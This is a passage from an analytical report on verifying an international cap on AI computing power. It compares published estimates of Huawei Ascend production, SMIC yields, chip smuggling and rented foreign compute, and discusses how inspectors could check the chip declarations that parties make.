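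For memory, the most useful machines to count are those that make through-silicon vias, the vertical copper connections between the layers of an HBM stack. Ordinary DRAM doesn't need these vias, so counting the machines helps to show how much of a memory plant's capacity could go to HBM. Some of the machines may be in other companies' buildings, because JCET and Tongfu are developing these steps for CXMT's wafers. The machines that bond the layers are a poorer guide to capacity because, as Patel and colleagues note, a producer can use older models at a lower speed without much extra cost.

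Toolmakers' financial accounts are a weaker signal. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of die-stacking machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI calls this evidence noisy. Besi's most advanced machines do hybrid bonding, which joins dies directly, copper to copper, and Huawei does not plan to use that method to stack logic in its Ascend chips until 2030.

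### Which inputs inspectors could observe

Scanners are large, few and hard to move, so inspectors could count them in a declared fab and record how many wafers each one processes. HBM is also fairly easy to track at its source. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron took practically all of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so if South Korea and the United States joined the agreement, inspectors could compare the three companies' sales records with buyers' declarations. Smuggled stacks would appear in the sellers' records, though under another buyer's name. Tracking Chinese HBM would require access to CXMT, XMC and any outside firm that stacks their dies.

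Packaging lines are more numerous. Li (2026), in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*, counts about 20 Chinese assembly firms entering advanced packaging. Inspectors would need access to all of them.

Inspectors could compare each plant's declared output with the parts that went in. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a similar check, which compares the components needed to make the chips sold with estimates of component supply. A party that declared 430,000 new 910Cs, for example, would have needed about 4.3 million HBM stacks at an 80% packaging yield.

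The comparison works only if inspectors can also check the failures. Suppose a plant receives 1 million stacks and starts 125,000 910Cs. At an 80% yield it finishes 100,000, but if it claims a 70% yield it can declare 87,500 and hide 12,500. The false claim implies 37,500 failed packages, when the plant has only 25,000, so inspectors should require it to keep its failures until they have counted and tested them.

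## Why outside estimates of yield and output disagree

Published estimates of SMIC's yield on AI dies run from 20% to 40%, and estimates of Huawei's accelerator output in 2025 ran from 200,000 to 805,000. Neither company publishes the true numbers. Much of the disagreement arose because people used the same word for different quantities, and because for a long time most of them did not know how many of Huawei's dies came from Taiwan.

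The lowest yield figure comes from CSIS, whose source said in early 2025 that about 16 of the 80 dies on a wafer, or 20%, were fully functional. The Financial Times reported a yield of roughly 40% in February 2025. Mizuho Securities analyst Vijay Rakesh estimated about 30% for the Ascend 910C and forecast shipments of 700,000 Ascends of all types in 2025, according to TechNode, which covers Chinese technology.

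The output figures are further apart. On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, gave Congress a figure of 200,000 Ascends for that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Three months later, Patel and colleagues expected 805,000. The same month, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025, in a story largely reproduced in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, have made newer estimates. Feith (2026) cited the Institute's forecast to the US Senate in *AI and the American Dream*.

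| Date | Source | Figure | What it measured | How the source knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | CSIS | 20% | SMIC's 910B dies that work at full performance | Industry sources |
| Early 2025 | CSIS | 75% | Assembled 910Cs that survive packaging | Industry sources |
| February 2025 | Financial Times, via CSIS | 40% | SMIC's "AI chip yield" | Two anonymous people |
| 2025 | Mizuho, via TechNode | 30% | 910C yield, stage not given | Analyst's estimate |
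| 2025 | Mizuho, via TechNode | 700,000 | Ascends shipped in 2025 | Analyst's forecast |
| June 2025 | US Commerce Department, via Bloomberg Law | 200,000 at most | Ascends that Huawei could make in 2025 | Government assessment |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 and 805,000 | Ascends shipped in 2024 and expected in 2025 | Model of die and memory supply |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc | 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies | Huawei's plan for 2026, including stored dies | People familiar with the plan |
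| 2026 | Epoch AI | 800,000 and 1.5 million | Ascends made in 2025 and expected in 2026 | Model, based for 2026 on memory supply |
| June 2026 | Institute for Progress, via Feith | Equal to 62,000–160,000 Nvidia B300s | Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 | Estimate from die and memory supply |

### What "yield" refers to

CSIS's industry sources rejected the Financial Times figure and said the yield was still 20%. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work at reduced performance. With the die layout from the earlier salvage example, if 20% of dies have no defects, about 40% are usable with at most one core switched off, so both figures could be accurate for the same wafers.

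Mizuho's figure could also describe the same factory. Suppose that out of 1,000 dies, 200 are perfect and 400 are usable. If a quarter of packages then fail, 300 dies end up in working accelerators, a yield of 30%. The sources may have meant other quantities. The layout in the example is partly a guess, and the yield may have risen, as the Financial Times reported. But an estimator who assumes the wrong definition will make a large error. For example, someone who subtracted packaging losses from a 30% yield that already included them would undercount accelerators by a quarter.

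A yield figure also applies only to one die made on one process. The figures in the table describe the 665 mm² die of the 910B and 910C, but SMIC now makes the Ascend 950, whose dies measure about 400 mm², on its newer N+3 process. Under the Poisson model, a defect density that gives a 20% yield on the larger die gives 38% on the smaller one. A report that SMIC had nearly doubled its AI-chip yield could therefore be true even if its defect density had not fallen.

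Teardowns don't settle the question. They examine chips that passed their tests, so they can't show how many others failed. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a phone processor made on SMIC's N+3 process. The teardown showed that SMIC can pack transistors more densely than before, though the chip is still much less efficient than foreign rivals.

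### Dies, accelerators and capacity

Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910C accelerators in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across all its products. Each 910C uses two dies, so the 910Cs need 1.2 million, which leaves up to 400,000 for other products. A reader who mistook dies for finished accelerators would think Huawei planned to make 1.6 million accelerators.

The gap between forecasts also depends on whether they are compared in dies or accelerators. SemiWiki gives Bloomberg's figure for 2025 as about 1 million dies. If 600,000 of them went into 300,000 dual-die 910Cs and the rest into single-die 910Bs, Huawei would have made 700,000 accelerators, which matches Mizuho's forecast. Patel and colleagues' forecast of 805,000 accelerators is only 15% higher, but it includes 653,000 910Cs. If the rest are 910Bs, that forecast amounts to 1.46 million dies, 46% more than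 Bloomberg's figure. The difference in dies matters more under a cap on computing power, because a 910C contains twice as much logic as a 910B.

Bloomberg's totals also include dies that Huawei already had in storage, and they depend on Huawei's guesses about future yields. The totals are plans for what Huawei would use in a year, so dividing them by SMIC's wafer count for that year does not give a yield.

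*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as saying that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". The Commerce Department did not explain whether this included accelerators with foreign dies. The figure would have been defensible as an estimate of what SMIC alone could supply. At CSIS's yields, 200,000 910Cs need about 2,800 wafers a month, or 14% of the 20,000 SMIC was processing at 7 nm. Patel and colleagues, who also counted foreign dies, considered the figure far too low.

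CSIS also calculated a capacity figure, but its result is 18 times Kessler's because it considered what would happen if SMIC devoted every 7 nm wafer to the 910C. At the 50,000 wafers a month that SMIC hoped to reach by the end of 2025, there would be enough good dies for 400,000 910Cs a month, or 3.6 million a year after packaging losses. CSIS calls it unlikely that SMIC would use all of this capacity for Ascends. Both figures are upper limits, not forecasts of what Huawei would ship.

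### The dies that TSMC made

Until 2020, Huawei could have TSMC make its AI chips in Taiwan. US restrictions then ended this, and outsiders generally assumed that Huawei's later accelerators contained dies from SMIC. But Huawei had obtained dies from TSMC through other companies, which appeared to be the customers. Epoch AI identifies one of them as Sophgo, which bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024.

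TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, examined one of these dies in October 2024. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, wrote that month that Huawei had obtained thousands of wafers through Sophgo, its affiliate Bitmain and other Chinese design firms. They called this a low volume compared with SMIC's production of the 910B, which they estimated at tens of thousands of wafers.

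In early 2025, government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei. By September, Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million and wrote that Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without those dies. Eleven months earlier, the same research firm had treated them as a minor supplement. At a 60% yield, 2.9 million good dies take about 60,000 wafers.

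The larger number, 2.9 million dies, is plausible but doesn't exactly fit the known payment. By the earlier estimate, Sophgo's $500 million bought wafers with about 4 million gross dies, so TSMC would have needed a yield of about 72%. That is high for perfect dies of this size, but reasonable if Huawei accepted dies with a core switched off. Purchases through companies other than Sophgo would also explain the difference.

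In October 2025, TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix in a Huawei 910C, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*. TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed a year before, and that it had stopped making and selling the chips involved.

The teardown showed that Huawei was putting foreign dies into its best accelerator, but not how often. If investigators opened twenty randomly chosen 910Cs and found TSMC dies in all of them, they could be 95% confident that at least 86% of 910Cs had them. With only one chip, they could be 95% confident only that at least 5% did.

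An estimate of SMIC's yield based on Ascend shipments would have been badly wrong. Patel and colleagues' figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to 1.3 million accelerators. If nearly all of the 2024 units were 910Bs, the accelerators contain about 2 million dies, and making them would have taken about 2.6 million, allowing for packages that failed. SMIC did make Ascend dies in those years, but the 2.9 million dies from TSMC would have been enough for all the shipments without them.

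Suppose an analyst believed that SMIC used 5,000 wafers a month for Ascends in 2025, enough for 4.8 million gross dies over the year. The 805,000 accelerators needed about 1.9 million good dies, so the analyst would conclude that SMIC's yield was 40%. If TSMC made half of those dies, SMIC's yield was only 20%. The analyst could also underestimate the yield by leaving out good dies that went into storage, of which there may have been many because memory was scarce.

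This problem should shrink with time. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its TSMC dies by about mid-2026. If it did, and has found no new foreign source, later shipments are better evidence of what Chinese fabs can do. An analyst would still have to know how many Chinese dies were in storage.

### Wafers that outsiders cannot place

Even an analyst who knew SMIC's yield exactly would not know how many of its wafers carried Ascends. Patel and colleagues calculate that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's advanced capacity could produce more than a million dies, and that all of it could support tens of millions a year. The number of Ascends depends largely on how many wafers are used for phone processors instead. Huawei needs SMIC for its phone processors, but rivals such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still buy theirs from TSMC, so China could move wafers from phones to AI without running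 short of phones.

Estimates of Ascend output also depend on who makes Huawei's other chips. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC was still making Huawei's server processors and network switches in 2025, again through intermediaries. If so, SMIC had more wafers left for Ascends than an estimate that assumes it makes all of Huawei's chips would suggest. If TSMC found and stopped those orders, SMIC might have to take them over, and Ascend output could fall with no change in yield or capacity.

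Fabs linked to Huawei are even harder to account for. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala estimated that this network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. US restrictions cover only some of the companies, even among neighbours. Pengjin, which could import nearly all advanced tools, was building across the street from PXW, which could not. At SMIC, an overhead track carried wafers between a restricted building and an unrestricted one. An estimator who treated the two buildings as separate fabs could easily assign the wafers to the wrong one.

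Tools can also move after delivery. CSIS's sources said that equipment from two companies, SiEn and Pensun, and from Huawei's fab in Dongguan went to SMIC's 7 nm plant in late 2024 and early 2025. SiEn and Pensun had never used some of their equipment. Import records would have shown this capacity at the three original sites, so an analyst who added it to a later estimate for SMIC would have counted the same machines twice.

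The output of these fabs is unknown. Feith refers to dozens of fabs reportedly making restricted chips for Huawei. Patel and colleagues mention reports that Huawei's fabs together could produce more than SMIC in 2026. If those reports are right, an estimate based on SMIC alone covers less than half of the relevant capacity. But the reports may describe what the buildings could hold, which was far from actual production at SMIC's 7 nm plant.

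### Repetition and interests

Several of the published figures share a source. TechNode took Mizuho's numbers from Wccftech, which took them from Mizuho. Notebookcheck's figure of 653,000 910Cs matches Patel and colleagues' number, and it lists their firm, SemiAnalysis, among its sources. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) cites SemiAnalysis for the growth of SMIC's die production and takes most of its other assumptions from the institute's earlier report, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025). Feith then cited the institute in the Senate. A reader of all these might think that a dozen analysts agreed, though most of the numbers come from two or three.

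Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 for 2025 is almost identical to Patel and colleagues' 805,000, but the agreement is weak confirmation. Epoch AI did its own modelling, but it uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of China's memory stockpile and memory production, so an error in those could affect both figures.

Many of the people who publish these figures have an interest in whether they are high or low. Kessler's office runs the export controls, and a low number suggested that the controls were working, although he warned Congress against "a false sense of security". The Institute for Progress argues against selling advanced Nvidia chips to China. Its case is stronger if Chinese output is small, because American chips would then add to China's supply instead of replacing Chinese ones. Nvidia would gain if lawmakers believed that Chinese output was large. Investors also have a stake. Shares in SMIC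 and Hua Hong rose more than 4% in Hong Kong after Bloomberg reported Huawei's plans.

However, motives are a poor guide to which figure is wrong. Patel and colleagues want tighter controls, as Kessler presumably did, yet their estimate for the same year was four times his. The information each source had is a better guide. Huawei's planners know their own yields but may be optimistic about next year's, while an analyst with good shipping data may know nothing about production inside the fab.

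### The 2026 forecasts in one unit

The forecasts for 2026 look even less alike because they use different units. The Institute for Progress and Erich Grunewald, an analyst of chip export controls, both count B300 equivalents (B300e), each equal to one Nvidia B300 accelerator. Grunewald expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300e in 2026 from all sources, with a 90% chance that the true number would fall between 150,000 and 600,000. He expected Ascends made in China to account for about a quarter of the total, or 80,000 B300e.

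Converting these to H100e requires choosing a number format. According to the Institute for Progress, the B300 is three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. If its 4-bit speed is 13,500 TFLOP/s, its 8-bit speed is 4,500 TFLOP/s, making it worth 2.3 H100e. Its Total Processing Performance at 4 bits makes it worth 3.4 H100e. Feith's testimony does not specify the format, so the table shows both conversions.

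| Forecast for Huawei in 2026 | As published | H100e, 8-bit conversion | H100e, 4-bit conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, low | 62,000 B300e | 141,000 | 211,000 |
| Institute for Progress, high | 160,000 B300e | 364,000 | 546,000 |
| Grunewald, Ascends made in China | about 80,000 B300e | 182,000 | 273,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | 192,000–230,000 | 192,000–230,000 |
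| Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million Ascends | 871,000 | 871,000 |

Epoch AI's forecast is about 1.6 times the next highest and more than six times the lowest. The forecasts differ mostly in which memory they count, and logic yield explains little of the gap. Grunewald thought that China was probably making dies in large quantities but lacked the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to turn them into accelerators, and Patel and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion.

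The largest part is the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory and accounts for 379,000 of Epoch AI's H100e. Without it, the total falls to about 490,000. Another 370,000 depends on foreign HBM, most of it from the stockpile that Patel and colleagues had expected to run out by the end of 2025. If that is also excluded, Epoch AI's total falls to about 120,000, lower than every other forecast in the table.

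The number of memory stacks in each accelerator makes a smaller difference. Patel and colleagues expected 2 million Chinese stacks for 2026. These would be enough for 910Cs totalling 192,000 H100e or, if the stacks were of the right type, 950DTs totalling about 253,000 H100e. The choice of product therefore changes the result by about a third for the same memory supply.

Grunewald's and Epoch AI's totals measure different things. Grunewald's 320,000 B300e convert to between 730,000 and 1.1 million H100e, a range that includes Epoch AI's 871,000. But he expected about 60% of the computing power in his total to come from legally imported Nvidia H200s, none of which had arrived by April 2026, according to Feith.

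These forecasts were also made for a debate in which a large error may not matter. The Institute for Progress puts Chinese output at 1–2% of American output in 2026, and Epoch AI puts Huawei's at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Either figure supports the conclusion that Huawei is far behind. But an inspector checking a declaration of 300,000 H100e would find it above one forecast and far below another.

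### Which of the 2025 forecasts held up

No official count exists, so the forecasts can only be compared with later estimates and with Huawei's finances. Kessler's forecast of 200,000 accelerators fits these worst. At that volume, Huawei's reported AI-chip revenue of $7.5 billion would imply a price of $37,500 per accelerator, almost twice the roughly $20,000 that Epoch AI considers reasonable for the newer Ascend 950DT. His figure may have been reasonable for accelerators made entirely from SMIC dies, but the press did not report it that way.

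Mizuho's figure of 700,000 accelerators and Patel and colleagues' figure of 805,000 are both close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000. However, at $15,000 to $20,000 per accelerator, the reported revenue would cover only 375,000 to 500,000. The revenue may leave out accelerators that Huawei kept or had not yet sold. The evidence is good enough to reject 200,000 as Huawei's total output, but not to choose confidently between 500,000 and 800,000.

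Patel and colleagues were less consistent about the supply of dies. They estimated that SMIC alone could supply enough for almost 1.5 million Ascends in 2025, but also wrote that Huawei could have produced 1.175 million if memory had been unlimited. Packaging losses might explain the gap, although Huawei also had dies from TSMC, which makes the gap larger.

Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that Chinese HBM would support 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026, and Epoch AI now expects 240,000. The agreement is not surprising, because Epoch AI takes its memory-wafer figures from their firm. But Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models, and Huawei later planned 750,000 accelerators that use it. Their forecast was probably about right on HBM but left out half of the accelerators that Epoch AI expects this year.

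### A test for a new yield claim

Someone who reads that SMIC's yield has reached a certain percentage can check the claim with a few questions:

1. **Which die is it?** A yield means little without the die's area and process. Convert it to a defect density before comparing it with the yield of another product.
2. **What counts as a pass?** Find out whether dies with disabled cores are included and whether the figure covers packaging. If the source doesn't specify, try each definition and see how much the output changes.
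3. **Who measured it, and when?** Follow the claim back to the first person who reported it. Several articles that repeat one analyst are one piece of evidence.
4. **Did anyone infer it from shipments?** If so, subtract dies from other fabs and add good dies still in storage.
5. **Does it fit the other numbers?** Multiply the yield by the wafers and the gross dies per wafer, then compare the result with the accelerators shipped and the memory available.

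By these standards, CSIS's 20% is the most useful of the 2025 yield figures, even though its source is anonymous. It refers to a die of known size and counts only dies that work at full performance. The 30% and 40% figures are too vague to use as best estimates, but an inspector should still test a declaration against 40%. If SMIC can sell dies with a disabled core, 40% may be closer to the share of dies that become accelerators a cap would have to count.

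## Estimating the chips a country already holds

Estimates of production cover only the chips that a party makes after the cap takes effect. For the chips it already has, inspectors start from its own declaration, and a false declaration can go unnoticed for years. Suppose a party holds 1.8 million H100e on the first day, declares 1.5 million, and reports all later production and trade honestly. Every balance starts from 1.5 million, so what inspectors find at the declared sites matches the records, and the unexplained difference is zero every year even though the party has another 300,000 H100e. If the party could run those chips as one cluster at the efficiency assumed for the 16-H100 threshold, it would finish a banned training run of 10^24 FLOP in under an hour.

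Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if an agreement tracks every new chip, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when a party joins. The opening declaration is then the best opportunity to cheat. Without a cap, an error in that declaration would soon stop mattering, because the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A cap stops most of that growth, so the error stays large compared with the total.

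### ChinaTalk's count of supply

The table shows ChinaTalk's estimate for each channel as of about the end of 2025.

| Channel | Middle estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 |
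| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

The estimate of legal imports is the most certain because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors. Most of the uncertainty is about the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the first export controls, so analysts have to guess what share went to China. Later models such as the H20 were made specifically for China. H20s make up 76% of the legally imported chips but only 48% of their computing power.

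Huawei accounts for 77% of the domestic figure, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Many contain dies made by TSMC, but a finished accelerator counts toward the stock wherever its dies were made. The next largest supplier is Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, with 470,000 chips equivalent to just 70,500 H100e. The range for domestic chips is fairly wide, partly because ChinaTalk's conversions to H100e are uncertain, especially for Huawei's chips. Some figures for smaller companies were also out of date, ending in mid-2025.

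The range for the total appears to come from adding the four low figures and the four high figures separately. This assumes all four estimates are wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely. The true total should therefore fall between 1.8 and 4.8 million more than 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a 90% range of 2.2 to 4.0 million.

### Chips in the country and chips rented abroad

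China's total is about 1.8 million H100e without the chips it rents abroad, which a territorial cap would count in their host countries. Adding up the low ends and the high ends of the component estimates gives a range of 1.1 to 3.0 million, which narrows to about 1.4 to 2.7 million if the errors are independent. Including the rented chips increases China's opening stock by more than half.

The rented chips are hard to count because no government collects the figures. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. It therefore assigned a range to each known project, the largest of which is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance. It then multiplied the result by a guessed factor to allow for unreported projects.

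*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that do not rent them out, and chips used by leading American AI developers. The remaining 9 million are available to rent, but most of their users are surely not Chinese. King considers a figure near 670,000 likely if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's figure may be higher mainly because of its multiplier for unreported projects.

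These rentals are legal under US law, and many are long-term. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal between Tencent and a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 Nvidia B200s, and notes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. At ChinaTalk's rate of 2.5 H100e per B200, Tencent's deal covers 37,500 H100e.

According to Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance have already used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes longer to travel to and from a foreign data centre. This seems wrong, or at least overstated, because a training run needs fast connections between its own chips, and the distance to the engineers matters much less. An agreement that capped only the chips inside each country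 would therefore leave a party free to train abroad unless the host country was also a member and monitored the run. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only Scher and colleagues' would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

It can also be unclear whether chips count as being inside a country. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these chips equal a third of the 1.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs system, so an agreement would have to specify whether chips stored there belong to China's opening stock.

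The 1.8 million figure is also nearly a year old. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei alone will add 871,000 H100e in 2026, so using the old figure as the opening stock for January 2027 would leave out about a third of the chips, even if the original count was perfect.

### How many chips were smuggled

Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the stock inside the country. ChinaTalk took a figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and added its own estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025. It produced the 2025 estimate with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, after US prosecutors announced a case involving servers made by Supermicro.

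ChinaTalk also treated the 140,000 chips from 2024 as 140,000 H100e, though CNAS had assumed that about a third of them were older A100s, each equivalent to about a third of an H100. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the CNAS figure at 136,000 chips, or 103,000 H100e. The correction is small compared with the range, but it shows how easily chip counts and H100e are confused.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Each smuggled chip leaves the legal supply chain abroad and then reaches a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the total at both points.

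The first estimate starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100e went missing or were on their way to China. Of this total, 89% comes from the Supermicro case and an apparent gap between the chips the cloud company Megaspeed bought and those it holds. Epoch AI reduces the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some of the chips may never have arrived. It then divides by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light. The result has a median of about 530,000 H100e and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

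The detection rate causes most of that spread. Epoch AI's median is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100e really reached China:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 188,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1,500,000 |

These results span almost all of Epoch AI's range for this method, even though each row uses the same number of confirmed chips. The median detection rate of 25% comes partly from research on other crimes, which suggests that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud comes to light. Epoch AI argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. That is reasonable, but no one has measured the rate for chips. It probably also varies by year, because an indictment can come long after a shipment, and more cases from 2025 may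 yet appear.

The second estimate is based on the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles, then adds chips that buyers obtained without going through a seller. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, a range taken from journalists' findings, with each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The largest seller in that range handles almost 60 times as many chips as the smallest, so this method is no more precise than the first. Its median is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

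Epoch AI averages the two methods' estimates, giving more weight to the first. The top of the combined range is 5.5 times the bottom, compared with about 9 times for the first method and 10 times for the second. Averaging narrows the range because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but this works well only if the methods are independent. Several cases appear in both sets of evidence, and both methods depend heavily on what reporters found, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the combined range.

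Customs records give some independent evidence that smuggling was large. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the servers in the $3.2 billion gap provided as much computing power per dollar as those in the Supermicro case, they would equal about 180,000 H100e. Customs offices often disagree about the origin and value of goods for innocent reasons, and some of these servers may already be in Epoch AI's list of cases. The gap doesn't help much in choosing between 300,000 and 1.6 million.

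Readers comparing published figures need to check the unit here too. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips. This is probably Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips, which equals about 660,000 H100e because many of them are fast Blackwells. ChinaTalk's similar figure of 452,000 is already in H100e.

Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's raises the estimated stock inside China to about 2.0 million H100e, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 3.0 million if the errors are independent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a separate estimate, based on customs and production data, that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. Ten per cent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is also 2 million, although the share may include chips delivered in 2026. Inspectors who had only these estimates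 could challenge a declaration of 1 million but would have no good reason to reject 1.6 million, even if the true figure was 2.5 million.

### Counting workloads instead of chips

The day after ChinaTalk published its count of supply, it published a second estimate based on how much computing power China's AI services need. The two authors compared results only after they had finished, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The ChinaTalk demand estimate works as follows:

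- Running finished models for users takes about 237,000 H100e working continuously. The largest single use is by businesses, at 50,000 H100e. Casual users need only about 1,000, even though there are about 300 million of them.
- Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep spare capacity. Dividing 237,000 by 0.55 gives 431,000.
- Training takes about 298 million H100-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% use, each chip provides 2,336 hours, so the work needs about 128,000 H100e.
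- Together these make a minimum of about 558,000 H100e. Many other chips are in transit, in reserve or awaiting installation. ChinaTalk assumes that 20% of the whole fleet is in use at any moment and divides by 0.2, which gives 2.8 million.

The last step multiplies the result by five, based on a 20% figure drawn from conversations and other people's guesses. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives estimates from 5.6 million H100e at 10% down to 1.9 million at 30%. The supply count has a similarly wide range, so the two central estimates could easily be close by chance. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both may be wrong in ways that happen to match.

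The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips that are working at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at night or between training runs. At an average moment, serving users takes 237,000 H100e and training takes about 34,000, or 271,000 in total. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure. This no longer matches the supply count, although it would if only 10% of chips were working at a given moment.

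ChinaTalk's forecasts show another weakness. If the work done for users grew fivefold in 2026, as global use recently has, the same formula would give China about 11 million H100e by the end of the year. China has no way to obtain the over 8 million extra H100e in a year, so operators would instead run their existing chips for more hours, and the 20% would rise. Workloads can therefore change a great deal while the number of chips hardly changes.

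The method is more useful to inspectors for setting a minimum. A party that visibly serves hundreds of millions of users must have enough chips to do so, and a declaration of fewer chips would be false. But an estimate based on demand leaves out chips that a party keeps switched off, and it doesn't show where the working chips are, so some of the 558,000 H100e may be in Malaysia.

### The Chinese government's figure

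A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, a government agency, put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 PFlops at the end of 2025, according to a reader's comment below ChinaTalk's first article. One PFlop is 10^15 operations per second. To convert the total to H100e, an analyst divides it by the speed of one H100, which depends on the number format and on whether the figure is dense or sparse.

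| Assumed meaning | Speed of one H100 | China's total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about 67 TFLOP/s | 23.7 million |
| 16-bit, dense | 989 TFLOP/s | 1.6 million |
| 16-bit, sparse | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 0.8 million |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 0.8 million |
| 8-bit, sparse | about 3,960 TFLOP/s | 0.4 million |

The new figure cannot be at 32 bits, because China would then have more computing power than all the AI chips sold in the world. Chinese officials have used that format before, though. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives China's national target for 2025 as 300 EFLOPS at 32 bits, or 300,000 PFlops. The new figure is more than five times that target, so the two probably use different formats.

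China's official figure looks most likely to be in dense 16-bit operations, because that reading gives 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside the country. But if the format is chosen because it matches ChinaTalk's count, the official figure can't also confirm that count. If the figure is in dense 8-bit operations, China's official total is less than half of what outsiders estimate.

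Besides the format, an analyst would need to know which chips the agency counted. The figure could include ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards, or computing power that companies had announced but not installed. It may leave out smuggled chips, although Epoch AI notes that selling them is not illegal within China, so their owners may have had little reason to hide them from Chinese officials. A list of chip models with the number of each would be best, because other parties could use it to calculate any total they needed.

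TPP, which adjusts for bit length, is a better unit than PFlops if a country will publish only one number. A 2025 US rule, since withdrawn, used TPP to cap most countries' imports of advanced AI chips. Each of these countries could import a total TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025).

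### Chips that fail or retire

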